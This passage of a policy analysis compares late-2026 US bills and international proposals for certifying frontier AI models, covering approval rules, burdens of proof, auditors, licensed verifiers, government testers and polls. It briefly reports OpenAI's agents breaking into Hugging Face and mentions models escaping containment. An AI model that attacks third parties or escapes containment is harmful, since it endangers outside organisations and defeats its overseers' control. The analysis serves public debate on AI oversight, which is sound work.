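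"Imminent" may have a weaker meaning in the bill than in ordinary use. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that certain kinds of incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist now but allow the harm to be years away, though a developer would surely dispute that reading in court.

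The procedure for stopping a model is the most careful part of the bill:

- The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lapses after 45 days at most.
- If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
- A final order needs written reasons and lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.
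- Every order has to state what would end it.
- A federal court can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

These rules put the burden of proof on the government and make perpetual deferral difficult, because a restriction ends unless someone justifies it again. But the standard is low, and the secretary or a hearing officer the secretary chooses decides whether the secretary has met it. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for the restriction. The controls on Fable 5 were based on possible use by foreign military intelligence, so the bill might not have prevented them.

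Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, not carelessness. They would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a traditional courtroom standard that is higher than the one the secretary must meet to act against a dangerous model. Supporters could argue that few firms would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them, and that a verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out not to meet the standard.

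Supporters quoted by the Office of Jay Obernolte liked the high spending thresholds, which spare smaller companies, and wanted one national rule instead of fifty state rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, argued that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but a competitive market of verifiers can. The credit-rating agencies are a warning against relying on competition when companies can choose who judges them. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill overrides state laws and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

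Trahan has since revised the bill, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he and Trahan are still talking. It describes the bill as the least prescriptive of the three current proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 as part of an AI safety package, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which puts the burden of proof on them, as drug law does. Independent organisations would do the verification, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's improvised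 approach into law.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared AI with social media, which he said Congress had wrongly left to regulate itself. He wanted independent monitors inside AI companies and noted that the biggest companies were asking for regulation. OpenAI had advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS.

Licensing can delay approval indefinitely, as happened with heart drugs at the FDA, and it favours companies that can afford the paperwork. These are serious drawbacks, but a legislator can reduce them with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. It is much harder to make up for a regulator that can't act until a model is already in use.

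The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they would test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also act before there was a finished model to test, by limiting how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and by requiring people to keep meaningful oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues point out that it could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

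Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill in November. In the Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. That gives developers the burden of producing evidence. Their evidence could still be wrong, and how much the bill demands will depend on the standards officials write. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while Anthropic took five months to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The secretary, however, would get the power to issue emergency orders almost at once.

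A separate Senate draft would have brought back the idea of reasonable care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show an imminent catastrophic risk to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The department would have to make its own detailed case, whatever an evaluator had concluded.

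The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In terms of the threshold formula, the court's instructions include B but omit L, the reverse of the mistake Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle. The omission may matter less than Calvin suggests, because the court would already have considered the danger when deciding whether there was a catastrophic risk. But a judge who followed the list closely could still refuse to block a model after finding such a risk, and the list contains only reasons to refuse.

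Outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. Like the July FRONTIER bill, the draft would override state frontier laws. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make blocking a model harder than it is now.

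Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim thought the draft put Anthropic's business ahead of safety, but acknowledged that it improved on FRONTIER in some respects, with good provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment or automate AI research.

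The case for the court is stronger than Anthropic's critics allow, because a court can protect developers against an official's grudge or mistake. In June a single official shut down the company's best models without publishing any evidence, and a judge who owed him no deference would have made him produce some. Congress could keep that protection while moving the burden of proof from the government to developers, who would have to prove safety to a regulator and could appeal to an independent court if the regulator refused approval.

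| Proposal | Standard | Who carries the burden | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; to stop a model, an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The government, to stop a model | A licensed verifier, then the commerce secretary | The model usually stays available |
| MONITOR | Approval before release | The developer | A new regulator, with independent verifiers | The model stays off the market |
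| SAFE AI | Safety standards set by the government | The developer, to meet the standards | Government evaluators and the commerce secretary | The secretary can block the release |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government | A federal court | The model stays available |

### The same test result under two bills

Suppose testers ask a new model 200 times to break into a simulated electricity network. It fails 199 times and appears to succeed once, but the record of that run is incomplete and the simulation may have been faulty. Before the test, experts thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the model could help an amateur cause a blackout, or odds of 1 to 19. They judge this result four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, which raises the odds to 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17 per cent.

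Under MONITOR, the developer would need approval. If the regulator required 99 per cent confidence in safety, 83 per cent would not be enough. Under the threshold formula, the regulator should refuse whenever the harm from a dangerous release would be more than 4.75 times the benefit of a safe one. The developer would then have a strong reason to repair the simulation and repeat the test, because it would be losing sales every week.

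Under Anthropic's draft, the model could go on sale while the Commerce Department prepared a petition. If the court used the ordinary civil standard and asked whether the model was dangerous, the government would lose, because a 17 per cent probability of danger is well below the more than 50 per cent required. The developer would have little reason to repeat the test, because a clear result could only hurt it. The government would want the test repeated but would depend on the access the law gave it.

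A government lawyer would argue that a 17 per cent chance of helping to cause a blackout is itself a catastrophic risk, so the court should ask only whether that risk probably exists. If the judge agreed, the same evidence could be enough to win. The justices in the benzene case likewise asked for proof of a significant risk rather than of particular deaths. Any bill that uses "risk" in its standard therefore needs to specify how large a risk counts.

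Of 100 models with this test result, about 83 would be safe and 17 dangerous. MONITOR would hold back the safe ones until more evidence came in, and Anthropic's draft would leave the dangerous ones on sale. Holding back 83 useful models may be the more harmful mistake if the worst that could happen is a blackout and the operator can restore power within hours, but not if an attack could cause irreparable damage.

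### Liability after harm

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state accused the company of endangering the public by building AI without safeguards. According to the complaint, the attack was a foreseeable result.

A suit of this kind applies a standard of safety after the harm has occurred. In an ordinary negligence case, the person suing has to show only by a preponderance of the evidence that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. OpenAI could argue that it believed its agents were isolated. California could point to the concerns that OpenAI's staff had reportedly raised months earlier, which would make it hard for the company to call the danger unforeseeable. A court can make OpenAI hand over internal documents, which METR has had to negotiate for.

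With liability, legislators don't have to predict which safeguard will matter, and a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to use what it knows about its own model. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft to help people harmed by AI systems sue the developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If developers were liable even when they had been careful, a victim like Hugging Face would need to prove only what the agents did and what damage followed.

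The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay. Suppose a model could cause $1 trillion of damage, its developer is worth $100 billion, and victims would have an even chance of winning. The developer can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss from a lawsuit would be $50 billion, a twentieth of the damage. It would have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, which worry a certifier of frontier AI most.

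Courts can't certify AI systems either. American federal courts decide actual disputes and don't give advice, so a developer can't ask a judge to declare its next model safe. Judges have no staff to test models and depend on the evidence the two sides choose to present. A court can order a company to stop a dangerous activity before harm occurs, and Anthropic's draft relies on that power. But if the court refuses, it has found only that the government didn't prove its case. Even if California wins, the judgment will be about how OpenAI isolated its agents in July 2026, and by then OpenAI will be testing different models.

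## Proposed certifiers, and whom experts and the public would trust

Courts mostly judge AI systems after something has gone wrong, so somebody else has to decide beforehand whether a model is safe enough. The four main candidates are private auditors, government-licensed private verifiers, a government institute or regulator, and an international body. A good certifier would need technical skill, access to the model and the company, independence, the power to stop a release, and enough public legitimacy for people to accept its decisions. No candidate currently has all of these.

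### Private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for private auditing. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits. AVERI's funders include an AI insurance company and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Several of the plan's other contributors have an interest in it because they work for organisations that could carry out the audits.

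Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and examine the whole company instead of one model. A correct finding about one model can be misleading, because the company may be using a more dangerous model internally or may loosen a filter after the audit. Parts that look safe separately can also be dangerous together, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face.

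The plan has four levels of assurance.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | What they could catch | Earliest feasible date, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Already feasible | $300,000–600,000 |
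| 2, moderate | Months | Also safety cases, samples of training logs, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | Carelessness and selective reporting of test results | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Everything about every model, including training data, and relevant internal messages | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
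| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and the hardware itself, with inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues assumed large investments soon after January 2026 when they set dates for the top two levels, and they call the costs very uncertain. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. Level 4 is based partly on arms control, and they think it might eventually be necessary for checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

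They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. At level 2, the auditors rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that customers get the same model they examined. But the auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so a dishonest developer could pass.

Two features would put more of the burden of proof on the developer. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw conclusions against it. A favourable finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed, for instance when the company gave the model new tools.

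Brundage and colleagues are less definite about payment. They say that a fee must never depend on the result, and that at level 3 someone other than the company must pay. For lower levels they list options, such as payment by insurers or a levy on the industry, without choosing one. They wanted progress on this by the end of 2026, yet under the commitments that six companies made in December, each company still hires its own auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a shared fund that would both choose and pay the assessors, much as in the Gujarat trial.

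The small number of clients is also a problem. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An auditor that earned all its fees from five frontier developers, in equal shares, would get 20 per cent from each. It would need other kinds of work, or the limit would have to be higher.

Under the plan, a non-profit would oversee the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It would set standards, re-examine audits and remove bad auditors' accreditation. Government would give final approval to its standards, and several governments could appoint members of its board. This would help with independence, but even a level 4 auditor could only report what it found, and stopping a release would still take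 a law or the company's consent.

### Verifiers with a government licence

The auditors Illinois requires check whether a company kept its promises. A licensed verifier would judge the product itself, a process that the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares to a crash test.

The idea goes back to a 2019 draft by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic. In the published version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Developers must hire one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on price and efficiency but aren't supposed to compete on quality, because any that miss the government's target lose their licence.

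Their example is a rule against models that help people make biological weapons. The government would announce a date after which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then license companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model can't give terrorists this kind of help. The experts would also decide what counts as high confidence, and replace that phrase with more specific requirements as they learned more. They would therefore have to answer the question the open letter left open, at least for one well-defined danger.

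Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that verifiers would compete on leniency, as credit-rating agencies did, because developers would choose and pay them. The threat of losing its licence restrains a verifier only if officials can tell when it has been too lenient, but their lack of expertise was the main reason for using private verifiers. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would need enough expertise to make the threat realistic.

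That is manageable for common harms such as car accidents, which officials can count, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose the government wants each model to have no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a lenient verifier passes models with a 1 in 1,000 chance. If it passes five models a year, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in the first ten years. A strict verifier would almost certainly have the same clean record. Officials would have to judge the verifiers by their methods, because they could learn almost nothing from outcomes until a catastrophe had happened.

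Weil would replace verifiers with insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose money. For this reason, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation. Weil concedes that the incentive fails for the worst catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Those would require public oversight as well as insurance, so someone in government would still have to judge the risk.

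Supporters of licensed verification have also become more cautious about competition. Fathom, which has done most to promote the idea, first described a voluntary system in which companies could seek a "gold standard" seal of approval (*Independent oversight marketplace for AI*). It now wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and thinks a competitive market is better suited to voluntary verification (*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*).

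States have started building parts of this system. Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, and their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register isn't due until January 2029, when the state will bar unregistered people from auditing compliance with its laws. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade group objected that California was writing its own rules before national and international standards were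 ready.

### Government testers

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) questions the use of private assessors. Governments use them when there are too many products for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could probably start sooner by testing their models itself than by building a new profession. Government testers would also be harder to capture, because they wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they judged. And they could use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that private auditors can't easily get.

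How far this works depends on the number of reviews as well as the number of companies. If five developers each released a model every month, there would be 60 reviews a year. If six people spent three weeks on each review, the government would need about 21 full-time testers. If they spent three months on each, it would need 90. Khan accepts that the number of models and internal uses could grow, and thinks a mix of government and private assessors would be reasonable.

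Britain's AI Security Institute is already about the right size for a certifier. According to Brundage and colleagues, it reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding at the end of 2025, while CAISI, its American counterpart, had substantially less. METR had between 21 and 50 employees. Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time at specialist non-profits and government institutes evaluating the safety of frontier models. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects hiring to be harder than paying for computing, because AI companies offer much higher salaries.

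Neither institute can forbid a release. Both test models only by agreement with the developers, so Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI.

OpenAI's proposed federal law would make testing by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models but wouldn't let CAISI block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, much as drug makers could under the American drug law of 1938. Khan, who analysed the proposal, suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. Anthropic published a different plan eight days later, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, although the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October gave the power to block releases to a court.

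Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with new models, and that one institution shouldn't have so much power over AI. The secret framework of 2026 supports their argument about power, since outsiders could not check whether officials treated companies equally. Their argument about government capacity is weaker than it was, because UK AISI has tested several frontier models before release and found important failures.

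The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, takes the opposite view. It wants government to test every covered developer's models from the start and inspect its safety practices. ARI says private verifiers might help later, but only government could impose binding consequences.

Companies can end up controlling a standard even when public officials administer it. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its tests with AI developers. Some help from developers is unavoidable, but Khan warns that if companies in effect write the tests, even a neutral law becomes "an industry regime". Publishing the methods and having outsiders check them would reduce that danger.

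China's government has published a precise pass mark for chatbots. Under a technical standard that Hadfield and Clark describe, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. A model could therefore pass while answering one forbidden question in twenty, which would be far too dangerous if the questions were about making a pathogen.

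### An international body

A national certifier can't do much about a dangerous model from another country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. National regulators would do most of the certifying. They would require risk assessments, and perhaps approval, before the largest training runs, and could later decide whether to allow a release. The international agency would check that each country's system met a common standard.

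It would grow in stages, starting with joint tests by national AI institutes and ending with inspections of data centres. Countries would have a strong reason to take part, because under a companion agreement only those with an approved system could import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The plan assumes that frontier models will continue to need huge concentrations of computing power. If developers no longer needed them, or a country made its own advanced chips, the threat to cut off supplies would be much weaker.

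When the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports this to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Most frontier AI developers are in those two countries. An AI agency with the same arrangement could expose a violation by either country, but that country could veto any punishment.

Existing arrangements are much weaker. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Commission but not China, formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Some of them have tested models together, but the network can't approve or refuse anything.

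Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). It also does not create an inspector or a certifier. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

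Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. According to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), he wants more than the Paris Call offers. His request would not itself create this system, and countries would still have to decide whether the overseers could enter a laboratory, what standard they would apply, and what would happen if a company failed to meet it.

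| | Private auditors | Licensed verifiers | Government institute or regulator | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | High, but few people have it | Could be high if the market attracts specialists | High in Britain, with less capacity in the United States | Would have to borrow national experts |
| Access | Whatever the developer allows | A licensing law could require it | By agreement now, though a law could require it | Only through member countries |
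| Independence | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | The same, with added pressure to compete on leniency | Free of developers' fees, but open to political pressure | Less dependent on one government, but exposed to its strongest members |
| Power to stop a release | None | Only if the law makes a certificate compulsory | None for the two institutes, though a regulator could have it | None unless members grant it |
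| Public legitimacy | People like independent experts, but nobody elected these | Depends on who sets the standard | Answers to voters, many of whom doubt its competence | Broad if most countries join, but remote from voters |

### What experts have said

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reports a survey on good practice at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In spring 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent it to 92 experts, and 51 replied, from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed that these companies "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". Equally large majorities wanted risk assessments and tests for dangerous abilities before release.

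The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and the 98 per cent doesn't represent all experts because the researchers chose whom to ask. The survey also asked about audits that companies *commission*, which means that the company chooses the auditor. That arrangement failed in Gujarat, and respondents weren't asked whether they would prefer an auditor whom somebody else appointed.

Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). Outside audits before release were again among the three most popular, with over 60 per cent agreement in each of four risk areas. The sample included specialists in areas such as critical infrastructure and discrimination, which shows that support for outside audits extends beyond people who work on AI safety.

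Neither survey asked how much risk the auditors should accept. A much larger survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues, came closer. Among those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, the median answer was 5 per cent. When the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, a different group gave a median of 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The difference suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

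Even a reliable estimate wouldn't show how much risk researchers would accept, because they estimated p in the threshold formula but not L or B. The survey also covered all future AI, so a certifier can't apply the figure to a particular model.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 American adults in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 62 per cent of the public and 53 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Similarly, 59 per cent of the public and 55 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

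### What the public has said

Polls that ask whether AI should wait until it is safe get large majorities.

| Poll | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | About 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, companies should develop superhuman AI | 64 per cent said not until someone proves it safe and controllable, or never |
| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether developers should have to prove their systems safe before release | 87 per cent in favour |
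| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | Over 3,000 US adults | Whether to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80 per cent in favour |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025 | 3,513 UK residents | Whether government or regulators should be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product | 88 per cent said this was important |

Two of these polls came from groups that campaign for restrictions, but the other two had similar results. Opinion hasn't softened since. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of US adults held that view, while only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly.

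The poll answers still don't establish what standard a certifier should apply. Three people could all tell a pollster that developers should prove AI is safe, yet disagree about what counts as proof. The first might accept a failure rate below one in 100 uses, the second might insist on less than one in a million, and the third might think no evidence could ever be enough. By the rule of three, meeting the first standard takes about 300 trials without a failure and meeting the second takes about 3 million, while the third amounts to a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute's figure makes these standards even harder to distinguish because it combines people who want proof with people who want superhuman AI never to exist.

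Most of the questions also leave out what people would lose by waiting. Gallup did mention slower development, but respondents could picture a delay of a month or of twenty years. A more useful poll would describe a specific benefit, such as a new treatment for a common disease, and ask three groups whether they would accept it along with a chance of a disaster that killed thousands. The chance would be 1 in 100 for one group, 1 in 10,000 for another and 1 in 1 million for the third. If support hardly changed between the groups, people probably wouldn't be thinking about the numbers, and lawmakers shouldn't infer a standard of proof from their answers.

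### Where the proposals and the public differ

When Gallup asked who should test AI for safety, 72 per cent of respondents chose independent experts, more than chose the government or the companies. The private auditors that companies promised in December will be working for the companies, and nothing in the poll suggests that respondents had such auditors in mind.

Most respondents to the British poll want someone in authority to be able to stop a harmful product, which neither private auditors nor the two government institutes can do. A licensing regulator could, but many Americans have little confidence that their government would regulate AI well. People can want strict rules and still doubt that officials will enforce them properly, so handing the job to a government department wouldn't be enough to earn public trust.

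"Independent experts" may also be harder to find than respondents imagine. Brundage and colleagues point out that many specialists in frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar anyone with shares in a company from leading its audit, but let shareholders help with it if they disclosed what they owned. Pollsters haven't asked the public whether a shareholder who helps on those terms counts as independent.
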